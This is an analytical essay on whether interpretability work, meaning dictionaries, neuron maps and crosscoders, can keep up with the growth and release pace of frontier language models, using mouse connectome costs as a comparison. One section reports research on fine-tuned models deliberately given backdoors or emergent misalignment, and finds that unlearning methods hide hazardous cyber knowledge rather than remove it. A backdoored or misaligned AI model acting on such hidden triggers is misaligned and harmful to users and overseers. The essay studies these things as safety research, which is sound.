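The disclosure doesn't refute the trend, because it covers only "most" models, and Anthropic's largest may have used more compute. Other developers may also need more compute than Anthropic. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude.

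Capability can grow faster than the network because developers keep training a model after pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for completing tasks such as writing code. This changes the model's weights but doesn't add neurons or layers.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives examples from Kaplan's data. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 149 on the same index. GPT-4.5 scored 137, although its pretraining loss was lower than o3's.

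OpenAI's own figures show the same pattern over a longer period. Its pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the progress came from training after pretraining.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures, leaving out one internal model. They found that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. Their organisation, METR, which tests what AI models can do, puts the range at four to ten times. Capability scores have not sped up by as much, and researchers disagree about why. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of text from its own codebase, so part of the change could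 be an artefact of the measurement.

Better algorithms can also lower the loss without a larger network. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that training methods new in 2026 give about three times as much effective compute. If so, a model that would have taken 3×10²⁶ FLOP to train now takes 10²⁶, and the developer can reach the same ability with a smaller network.

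These gains don't add to the work of listing neurons, because the list stays the same length or gets shorter. They may add to the work of building a dictionary, though, since a more capable network of the same size may represent more concepts.

### How large the networks are

At six FLOP per parameter per token, as before, the compute for pretraining is

C = 6 × N × T

where *C* is the compute, *N* is the number of parameters that run on each token and *T* is the number of tokens. Developers who increase compute usually get the best results by increasing *N* and *T* together. If they keep *T* at a fixed multiple of *N*, compute grows with the square of *N*, and a fivefold rise in compute makes the network only about 2.2 times larger.

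A mixture-of-experts model runs only a small part of its parameters on each token, so the table gives both the active and total parameter counts.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, largest version | 27 billion | 27 billion | published |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | published |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | published |
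| Claude Opus 4 series | about 3.6 trillion | about 450 billion | outside estimate |

The largest open models now have trillions of parameters, and Cammarata's audits of neurons have included models of that size. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish parameter counts for their main commercial models.

The Opus estimate is Nesov's and can be derived from the rule above. Before Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov assumed 3×10²⁶ FLOP and 120 tokens per active parameter, which gives 650 billion active parameters. Afterwards, Nesov cut the compute to a quarter and the ratio to 60, which gives 450 billion. Nesov also assumed that one parameter in eight is active, which gives a total of 3.6 trillion. Correcting the fourfold error in compute and halving the ratio together lowered the estimate by less than a third, though the ratio of 60 is also a guess.

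Each kind of mapping work grows at a different rate as models get larger. A plain transformer with *L* layers of width *d* has about 12·L·d² parameters and 4·L·d neurons. If a developer only widens the network, a model with 2.2 times as many parameters has about 1.5 times as many neurons. Gemma 3 comes in versions from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the largest has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest but 36 times as many neurons. At that rate, a model with 2.2 times as many parameters would have 1.9 times as many neurons.

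If the 450 billion active parameters sat in 100 plain layers, the width would be about 19,000, and about 8 million neurons would be active per token. At that width, the chip rental for a billion features at every layer would be about $1.7 billion, up from $360 million in the example in the section on dictionaries, which assumed a width of 4,096. Including the inactive blocks, the model would have roughly 60 million neurons. At the labelling prices given earlier, describing them would cost about $12,000 and checking the descriptions about $400,000.

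Adding blocks to a model without widening it increases the number of neurons but not the compute needed to train a given dictionary. Dictionaries are therefore much easier to scale to deeper models than to wider ones.

Prices are also weak evidence that capability no longer requires ever-larger networks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model matches the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1 on most work and costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5. OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as having nearly the intelligence of GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the standard price per token. A smaller active network is one likely reason for the lower prices, but cheaper chips and pricing strategy can also reduce them.

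### How often a new model arrives

From 1 January to 22 September 2026, Anthropic released eight flagship models, or one every 33 days, and OpenAI released six, or one every 44 days, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, 2026). Anthropic's average interval fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 days in the second. Including the later releases in the table below, each company had released at least nine by the end of November.

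| Line of models | Releases | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 July), 5.5 (22 September) | about 2 months |
| Claude Fable and Mythos | 5 (June), 5.1 (early September), 5.2 (9 November) | 2 to 3 months |
| OpenAI's flagships | GPT-5.6 (26 June), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6.2 (by 30 November) | 2 to 3 months |
| OpenAI's other GPT-6 models | Sol and Luna (22 September), 6.1 Sol (29 September), 6.1 Terra (26 October) | 1 to 4 weeks |
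| Google's Gemini | 3 Pro (18 November 2025), 3.8 Flash (early September 2026) | shorter than the gap between these two |

Most of the dates come from company announcements and same-day press reports. *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5* (Deutscher, 2026) dates GPT-5.6, and *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) covers the start of the GPT-6 series. *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch* (Pritchard, 2026) reports the brief first release of Claude Fable 5. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (Epoch AI) dates Gemini 3 Pro, and *AI Watch* (The CODEW, 2026) lists Gemini 3.8 Flash among four launches within 72 hours. The jump in version numbers shows that Google released other models in between, so those two dates can't give the interval between its successive releases.

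Many releases are not new networks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says the two are the same model with different safeguards, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the same of the later pair. Developers have not confirmed that any other recent releases in the table share a base model, meaning the network after pretraining.

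Other models probably share a base too. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further pretraining, and that Opus 5 may be an earlier stage of the network that became Opus 5.5. The three Claude Sonnet models have matching losses, which would also fit a shared base, though separate networks could reach the same loss. For open models, this information is public. DeepSeek, for example, made R1 by training its V3 model further.

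For this reason, Epoch AI counts only new training runs and treats V3 and R1 as one model. By that count, new large networks appear much less often than new releases. In a typical year, about three notable models have used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

If active parameters grow 2.2-fold a year and a developer releases a model every 33 days, each release has on average about 8% more active parameters than the one before. But the growth comes in jumps. The number doesn't increase between variants of one network, and it at least doubles when a larger network replaces it. Nesov expects Anthropic's next larger pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January 2027, to use about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP. That is five times the compute he assumes for Fable 5, so the network would be about 2.2 times as large.

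The short intervals still limit how long a map stays useful. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company regularly retires older models as it launches new ones, and that requests to retired models fail. Individual features can be retired first. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced on 30 October that the fast version of Opus 4.8 would end a month later, six months after the model came out. How much of a map still applies to a new model depends on what that model shares with the old one, which the next section examines.

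### Does a larger model use more neurons on each token?

To explain a model's response to one prompt, researchers must account for the neurons it used, and a larger model could use a smaller share of its neurons but still use as many or more. The 23 open models that inneratom-ai tested have between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the test finds the smallest number of neurons that can be kept on each token without raising the model's loss by more than 2.9%, the rise that Tigges and colleagues had measured in a single model.

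In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, the larger versions needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons rose from about 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed per token rose 20.5-fold.

The relationship is easier to compare across models as an exponent. If the neurons needed grow as the total number of neurons raised to the power *k*, then *k* = 1 means that the two grow in proportion, and *k* = 0 means that larger models need no more neurons than small ones. For Gemma 3,

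k = ln 20.5 / ln 36 ≈ 0.84

so doubling the neurons in the model raises the number needed on each token by about 79%. This is below proportional growth, but not by much. The table instead measures the exponent against parameters, which all four families report.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Exponent against parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold | 0.66 |
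| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold | 0.57 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold | 0.43 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold | 0.24 |

The Granite models span only a fourfold range of sizes, which is too narrow to estimate an exponent well. Design matters as much as size, since the largest OLMo model needs fewer neurons than a Granite model less than a third as large. The post also found a rise between two mixture-of-experts Granite models, and attributes most of it to the larger one having more layers.

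The study is a forum post from a group that had not posted there before, and all its models are far smaller than frontier models. Extending the Gemma 3 trend to 450 billion parameters would give about 1.8 million neurons per token, and extending the Granite trend would give about 450,000. Both figures are guesses, because the largest model in the study has fewer than 45 billion parameters and the Opus estimate describes a mixture-of-experts model.

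The fixed allowance of 2.9% may also make the exponent too low. By Bushnaq's argument, giving up 2.9% probably removes more capability from a large model than from a small one, so larger models would have to keep more neurons to hold the lost capability constant. The test also ranks neurons by how strongly they fire. Ranking them by their effect on the output might require fewer, as Arora and colleagues found on their grammar task, where about 200 neurons were enough.

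That result shows why the work of explaining a prompt need not grow with the number of neurons per token. To learn why a model chose "are" over "is", a person can ignore nearly everything else the model computed on that word. A complete explanation must account for every neuron, and that work may grow faster than the number of neurons, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of that number. A model with 20.5 times as many neurons has about 420 times as many possible connections.

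Longer tasks also take more work to explain, even if the network stays the same size. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 wrote a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In 2025, circuit tracing took hours of labour for prompts of tens of words, so explaining a 30-hour run in full would be infeasible.

### How many concepts a wider dictionary finds

A team building a dictionary mainly needs to know how wide it must be to hold the concepts a larger model has learned. Rarer concepts need wider dictionaries, so the simplest assumption is that each new entry captures the most common concept still missing.

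Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turned that picture into a mathematical model and looked for ways it could fail. They assume that the *i*-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to

1 / i^(1+α)

where a larger α means that frequencies fall off faster. Each concept that the dictionary misses adds to its error in proportion to how often it occurs. If every concept is a single direction, one entry captures it completely, so the best use of *N* entries is to spend one on each of the *N* most common concepts. A dictionary twice as wide then finds twice as many.

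Some concepts may not be single directions. A model might, for example, arrange the days of the week around a circle, so that no one direction stands for "day of the week". Michaud and colleagues call such a concept a feature manifold, because its values fill a curve or surface. When they trained small dictionaries on points from a circle, the error fell as more entries covered the circle, each representing a shorter arc. The circle could take up dozens of entries before the error stopped falling.

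Those entries are then unavailable for rarer concepts. Suppose the error on a manifold shrinks as 1/n^β when the dictionary gives it *n* entries. A small β then means slow but lasting gains. Training adds each entry where it lowers the total error most, and the outcome depends on which exponent is larger.

When α is smaller than β, the gains from covering common manifolds run out quickly, and the number of concepts found stays proportional to the width. When β is smaller than α, another entry on a common manifold often lowers the error more than a first entry for a rare concept. The number of concepts found then grows only as

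N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, the exponent is 0.8. A dictionary ten times as wide would find about six times as many concepts, and finding ten times as many would take a dictionary about 18 times as wide. A single manifold is enough to cause this shortfall. In one simulation where the most common concept was a manifold and all the others were single directions, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million concepts.

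Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way, since nobody has measured α or β for a real model. Some of their evidence is reassuring. The dictionaries stopped adding entries early when points on the artificial manifolds also varied in distance from the centre, a geometry the researchers consider possibly realistic. It would also help if concept frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first and the third a third as often. That corresponds to an α near zero, which is smaller than almost any β.

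The model assumes that concepts occupy directions at right angles to one another and that each dictionary entry responds to only one concept. The paper acknowledges that real dictionaries violate both assumptions.

The same frequency curve allows a rough estimate of the number of concepts in a larger model, which none of the above gives. Suppose a model learns a concept once that concept has appeared a fixed number of times in its training text. A model trained on more text then learns rarer concepts, and the number it learns grows as the amount of text to the power 1/(1+α). With compute growing fivefold a year and text growing in proportion to active parameters, the amount of text grows 2.2-fold a year. The number of concepts would then grow 2.2-fold a year if α is zero and 1.7-fold if α is 0.5.

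The table compares this with the other quantities, all on the assumption of fivefold growth in compute.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 2.2-fold | text grows in proportion to them |
| Neurons in the model | 1.5- to 1.9-fold | only the width grows, or the model grows as Gemma 3 does |
| Neurons needed per token | 1.2- to 1.7-fold | the Granite trend, or the Gemma 3 trend |
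| Concepts represented | 1.7- to 2.2-fold | α of 0.5, or of zero |

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that fivefold may be too high for some developers, and if so, every row would be lower. The concept row could still be too low, because it ignores better algorithms. If a model with a lower loss represents more concepts, the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 would mean that the number of concepts has recently been growing faster than parameter counts suggest. That growth would add work for a team that trains dictionaries but would barely affect one that maps neurons.

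## How much of one model's map carries over to the next?

Each leading developer releases a new flagship model every month or two, so a team that started every map from scratch would rarely finish one before it was out of date. Carry-over, the share of one model's map that remains valid for its successor, depends mostly on whether the two models share a base model.

A developer can make a successor by fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on new examples or tasks. The successor then has the same layers and neurons as the original, so neuron 500 in layer 10 is still the same unit, though its weights may have shifted.

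If the developer pretrains a new network, this correspondence disappears. Training starts from random weights, and the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change what the layer computes. Two networks could learn exactly the same things without having matching neurons in the same places. Their residual streams have no common coordinates either, and may differ in their number of dimensions.

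### Successors with the same base model

The easiest option is to run the old dictionary on the new model's activations and check how well it reconstructs them. According to the forum post *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, the outcome depends on the model and the fine-tuning. For Google's Gemma 2B, the base model's dictionary performed poorly on the fine-tuned version, but similarity scores suggested that some features still transferred. Where a dictionary still fits, most of its labels should remain usable too.

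A map of neurons has no dictionary to refit, but fine-tuning could change what the neurons do. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. Other researchers had built these models to misbehave. Some had a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only after a hidden trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general.

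The same work tested methods for making a model unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A map of where the base model stores that knowledge might therefore stay useful after the developer trains the model not to reveal it.

There is similar evidence for reasoning models, which matters because much recent progress has come from training after pretraining. One of their useful habits is backtracking, or abandoning a line of reasoning to try another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* identifies a direction in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, and shows that steering a reasoning model built from it with that direction makes the reasoning model backtrack. The habit therefore seems to come partly from something the base model already had.

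These results come from small open models, and frontier developers may fine-tune for much longer. Some releases may also fall between the two kinds of successor. If Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further pretraining, as Nesov guesses, its neurons are still in the same places, but their functions may have changed more than in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Mapping only what changed

If most of a map survives fine-tuning, a team can save labour by studying only the differences between the original and fine-tuned models, which is called model diffing. The simplest version needs no dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers ran a model on random text before and after fine-tuning, then subtracted one set of activations from the other for only the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the model's activations, the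 model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. However, they had fine-tuned their models on a single narrow subject. A commercial model's training covers many subjects, so the difference may be harder to read.

A crosscoder gives a more detailed comparison. It is a single dictionary trained on two models, A and B, at once. Each feature has one score per token but two directions, one for each model:

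x̂(A) = b(A) + f₁·w₁(A) + f₂·w₂(A) + …

x̂(B) = b(B) + f₁·w₁(B) + f₂·w₂(B) + …

If a feature's direction has almost zero length in model A, the feature helps reconstruct only model B's activations, and researchers treat it as unique to B.

A crosscoder saves labour but not compute. By the arithmetic in the section on dictionaries, training one with F features takes about 12·F·(d_A + d_B) FLOP per token, where d_A and d_B are the widths of the two models. If the models have equal width, that is twice the compute needed to train an ordinary dictionary with F features on the new model alone.

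In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. A crosscoder trained in the original way found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were artefacts. The original method penalises long directions, which could shrink a concept's direction in the base model to zero when the concept was only weaker there. In other cases, the crosscoder represented the base model's version of the concept with a different combination of features.

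The team then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the highest scores across a batch of text and has no length penalty. Most of its chat-only features were genuine. Some responded to harmful requests, and others responded to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

The team also measured how much of the difference between the two models the crosscoder captured. They added its features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the predictions with the real chat model's. This closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens they scored. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than its features did.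 Someone who studied only the changed features would therefore miss much of what fine-tuning changed.

A crosscoder also doesn't show whether a chat-only feature is new or an old one that now fires on different text. This matters for circuits because a feature can keep its label while its connections change, which may make a graph traced in the old model incorrect.

### Successors with a new network

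When the developer has trained a new network, a team needs some way to translate between the two sets of activations. In model stitching, it learns a linear map from one model's residual stream to the other's:

h_B ≈ h_A·P + b

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same token, P is a table of numbers and b is a fixed offset. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned such maps in both directions between small and larger models of the same family, and used them to transfer dictionaries. One map converts the larger model's activations into the small model's space, the small model's dictionary processes them, and the other map converts the result back.

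The team tested the maps by passing activations from one model into the later layers of another and measuring the prediction error.

| Pair | Small model | Larger model | Small model's activations in the larger model | Larger model's activations mapped down and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

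The last column shows that mapping the larger model's representations into the smaller model's space and back preserves most of their content. The Gemma pair loses the most, and after this mapping its larger model predicts worse than the smaller model does on its own.

Dictionaries transferred this way, without further training, performed much worse than dictionaries trained on the larger model. The team reports that dictionaries moved from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left 21% to 42% of the variation unexplained. One reason is that the smaller model has fewer dimensions. For example, Pythia 70M has 512 and Pythia 160M has 768, so a transferred dictionary can't represent anything in a third of the larger model's dimensions.

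A transferred dictionary still made a good starting point for further training. On the Pythia pair, training from it reached about 90% explained variation with 30% to 50% fewer FLOP than training from random values, even counting the FLOP used to learn the map. For small dictionaries, learning the map took more compute than it saved. The estimate excludes the compute needed to run the two models and record their activations.

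This is also the closest available measure of how much a team would save by continuing to train an old dictionary on a fine-tuned successor. The saving is probably larger in that case, because the two models share coordinates.

Single directions transferred better than whole dictionaries. A probe trained to recognise a concept in Pythia 70M was about as accurate on Pythia 160M's translated activations as a probe trained directly on Pythia 160M. Directions that make a model answer in another language still worked after transfer for some languages but worked poorly for others.

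Each of these pairs is an easy case, because the two models come from one family and learned from the same data. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) note in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that new releases often have new architectures. They trained the first crosscoders on pairs of models with different architectures, starting with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to line up matching stretches of text. They also reserved 5% of the features for concepts found in only one model, because an ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features and miss the exclusive ones.

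One feature found only in Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one found only in Llama controlled claims that the United States is superior to other countries. In a second comparison, the researchers found a feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they had not known about beforehand.

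Most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers recommend the method for finding candidates to check. The results don't measure carry-over, because the team set the proportion of shared features at 95% in advance. An experiment on flattery gives better evidence that the shared features correspond. The researchers took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users and translated it through the shared features into Qwen's activations, and Qwen became flattering in much the same way.

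In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reported that learned features were largely universal between models, so lessons from one might apply to others. If so, the labels from an old map could help a team label a new one, though the team would still have to find each feature again.

### Dictionaries that disagree about the same model

All these comparisons depend on the old dictionary being a reliable map of the old model. Researchers test this by training several dictionaries on the same model and text, changing only the random seed that sets their starting values. If the dictionaries describe the model's own concepts, they should agree.

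*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on the same data, using Llama 3 8B and Pythia 160M. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses Pythia 70M and varies the number of features allowed to be active on each token. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses 96 dictionaries trained on GPT-2. All three groups counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

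| Model | Features in the dictionary | Dictionaries compared | Share of features that reappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 2 | 30% |
| Pythia 160M | 33,000 | 2 | 42% |
| Pythia 70M, 64 active | 8,192 | 3 | 64% |
| Pythia 70M, 128 active | 8,192 | 3 | 56% |
| Pythia 70M, 256 active | 8,192 | 3 | 3% |
| GPT-2, 64 active | 16,384 | 96 | about 75% on average |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Paulo and Belrose used the strictest test, because they paired features one to one and required both the encoder and the decoder directions to match. In the 256-active row, most features had almost stopped firing, but even among the live ones, only about 16% were stable.

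A measurement of carry-over therefore needs a baseline from two dictionaries of the same model. Two such dictionaries can match on only 30% of their features, so a 30% match between an old model's dictionary and a new model's would not show that most of the model's concepts had changed.

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between runs fell as dictionaries got wider and rose with longer training. Features missing from one run were often interpretable, so any single dictionary probably leaves out some real concepts. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

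*Position* (2025), which urges the field to prioritise consistent features, argues that agreement between runs is a good guide to whether a dictionary is correct. In artificial data with known features, dictionaries that agreed with one another also tended to match the true features. Low agreement therefore suggests that a dictionary has not found a true set of features.

However, the unstable features seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and that their labels more often described word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them barely affected how well the dictionary reconstructed GPT-2's activations, even when the team removed four unstable features for every stable one.

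The unstable features also fell in roughly the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently. The feature manifolds from the previous section are one possible reason. Two dictionaries can cut the same circle into arcs at different points, so few of their features would match even though both describe the same structure.

A team can therefore make a dictionary more reliable before trying to carry it over to another model. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and contained few unstable features. However, this method requires training several dictionaries for each map, which would take a lot of compute at the widths a frontier model may need.

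Lim and colleagues try to identify stable features from a single run. Their classifier uses six measurements of each feature, such as how often it fires and how close its direction is to its neighbours' directions. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. Features with close neighbours were more likely to reappear, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models and, after its inputs were rescaled, on GPT-2. All the test models were tiny by current standards.

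Training on less text saves money but makes a dictionary harder to reproduce. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 2 2B dictionaries from smaller training sets with one trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched those of the 500-million-token dictionary. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A team that wants to reuse its features should check that they reappear in another dictionary.

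Two teams mapping the neurons of one model don't have this problem, since both start from the same list. Fine-tuning doesn't change that list, so neurons are the better basis for a map across releases that share a base model. When the base model changes, the team has to match the old neurons to the new ones or describe the new ones from scratch, which would be cheap at the prices given earlier.

### One reference mouse for many laboratories

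A connectome doesn't go out of date, but it describes a single animal, so other laboratories can rely on it only to the extent that their own mice are wired the same way.

Flies offer a first test because, as Zanichelli and colleagues note, researchers now have several complete connectomes of adult flies. In 2024 Philipp Schlegel and colleagues compared a complete map of one female fly's brain with an earlier, partial map of another's. They matched nearly all the neurons in the partial map to similarly shaped neurons in the complete one. The wiring was broadly alike, though the flies occasionally differed in their connections and in how many cells of a type they had.

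Cell types were less dependable. The team couldn't reliably find about a third of those researchers had proposed from the partial map, so it redefined a type as a group of cells that are each more similar to cells in a different brain than to any other cell in the same brain. Interpretability researchers use much the same test when they keep only features that reappear in an independent dictionary.

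The male fly map adds another individual, but a difference between it and a female map could come from sex or from individual variation. Telling these apart would require maps of several flies of each sex.

Nobody has measured how much whole mouse brains vary, because there are no two whole-brain maps to compare. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so researchers will probably have to compare cell types and their usual connections rather than match individual cells. If these vary widely between mice, a useful reference would need maps of several mice, though the later maps should cost less than the first.

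## At what rates would coverage rise, hold or fall?

Mapping a mouse brain takes a fixed amount of work, so any steady budget will eventually pay for a full connectome. The calculation is different for frontier models, because some or all of the interpretability work starts again each time a developer replaces the model.

### A finishing date for the mouse

Let *W* be the cost of the whole map at today's prices, *B* the yearly budget and *h* the number of years it takes for the cost of mapping to halve. After *t* years a dollar buys 2^(t/h) times as much mapping as it does now. Adding up the work that the budget buys over *t* years, and setting the total equal to *W*, gives the finishing date:

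t = h · log₂(1 + W · ln 2 / (B · h))

Suppose the map costs $10 billion today, near the low end of Wellcome's 2023 estimate, and the budget is $100 million a year.

| Cost halves every | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| never | 100 |
| 5 years (the worm-to-zebrafish rate) | 19 |
| 3 years (a guess between the two measured rates) | 14 |
| 16 months (the fly rate before 2024) | 8 |

The completion date isn't very sensitive to the starting figures. If costs halve every three years, an $8 billion map would take 13 years and a $22 billion map 17 years. The NIH's BRAIN CONNECTS programme spends an average of $30 million a year, and even at that rate, the $10 billion map would take 19 years.

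Most of the progress comes late. In the 14-year case, the project does about 17% of the work in the first seven years and half in the last three, so anyone judging it by coverage at the midpoint would think it was failing.

Imaging and segmentation may not get cheaper as fast as proofreading. If they stay at about $1 billion, the team could spend its first ten years on them, since they have to come first. By then the cost of proofreading would have fallen from $9 billion to about $0.9 billion, and the project would finish in year 15, only a year later than before.

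A less certain assumption is that prices will fall even if no one pays for better tools. Much of the past drop came from projects that built their software as they mapped, so a funder who waited for lower prices might wait a long time.

### Coverage of a model that gets replaced

For a model, let *M* be the mapping throughput per year, *T* the release interval in years, and *W* the work needed for a full map of the new model, in the same units as *M*. Carry-over, *u*, is the share of the new model's map that a complete map of the old model would supply. If coverage of the old model was *c*, coverage of the new one by the time its own successor arrives is

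c′ = u · c + M · T / W

The first term is what the old map contributes, and the second is what the team adds during the interval. If all four quantities stay the same from one release to the next, coverage settles at the level where c′ equals c:

c = M · T / ((1 − u) · W)

Coverage can't exceed 1, so if the right-hand side is larger than 1, the team finishes the map before the next release. The new work per release is (1 − u) · W.

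A team that could map a whole model from scratch in one year would have a *T* of 0.09 at Anthropic's average release interval of 33 days. With no carry-over, its coverage would never get above 9%. With 50% carry-over, coverage would settle at 18%, and with 90% carry-over, at 90%. But even with 90% carry-over, a team that started with no map would reach only 62% after a year.

Coverage rises from one release to the next, once it has settled, if throughput grows by a larger factor than the new work, after adjusting for any change in the interval:

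M′/M > [(1 − u′) · W′] / [(1 − u) · W] × T/T′

Each mark represents the later release. Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days to 26 during 2026. A team whose carry-over and work per model stayed the same would have had to raise its throughput by 77% to keep its coverage steady.

If *T* and *u* don't change, they drop out of the condition, and whether coverage rises depends only on whether throughput grows faster than the work. Carry-over then affects how high coverage is but not whether it is rising. But if carry-over falls from 90% to zero because the developer has pretrained a new network, the new work rises tenfold at once. Coverage will therefore tend to climb through a series of releases that share a base model and drop when the base changes.

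### How much compute a laboratory might spend on mapping

There are few published figures for throughput, and Anthropic's is the most useful. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that all safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in one week, 13 to 20 July. Interpretability is one part of safety work, so its share was probably smaller.

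Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of over a million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. It also finds that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, from 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. If Anthropic's grew at the same rate, it had about two million by July 2026. If half of those were used for research and development, which is a guess, and 6% of that half went to safety, safety work had about 60,000 H100-equivalents.

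In the earlier example of a frontier model with 100 layers and a width of 19,000, training dictionaries with a billion features per layer would take about 850 million chip-hours, or $1.7 billion in chip rental. Using all 60,000 chips, this would take about 1.6 years. If a tenth of the chips were used for this (another guess), it would take 16 years, and Anthropic would have replaced the model many times by then.

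The same 6,000 chips could train a dictionary with 16 million features for every layer in about three months. A laboratory could therefore have a dictionary for every layer, which is complete coverage by one measure, and still cover only a small part of the model's rarer concepts.

### Three kinds of map, three years on

The work of training wide dictionaries grows with the number of concepts, the width of the model and the amount of training text. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the number of concepts grows 1.7- to 2.2-fold and the model's width about 1.5-fold. Wider dictionaries also need more text, 1.4 to 1.7 times as much each year if Gao and colleagues' scaling rule holds at this size. Together, these increase the work 3.6- to 5.6-fold a year.

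Under the same assumptions, dictionary work grows as training compute to a power between 0.8 and 1.1, however fast training compute grows. A team that always received a fixed fraction of the model's training compute would therefore keep roughly the same coverage or gain a little.

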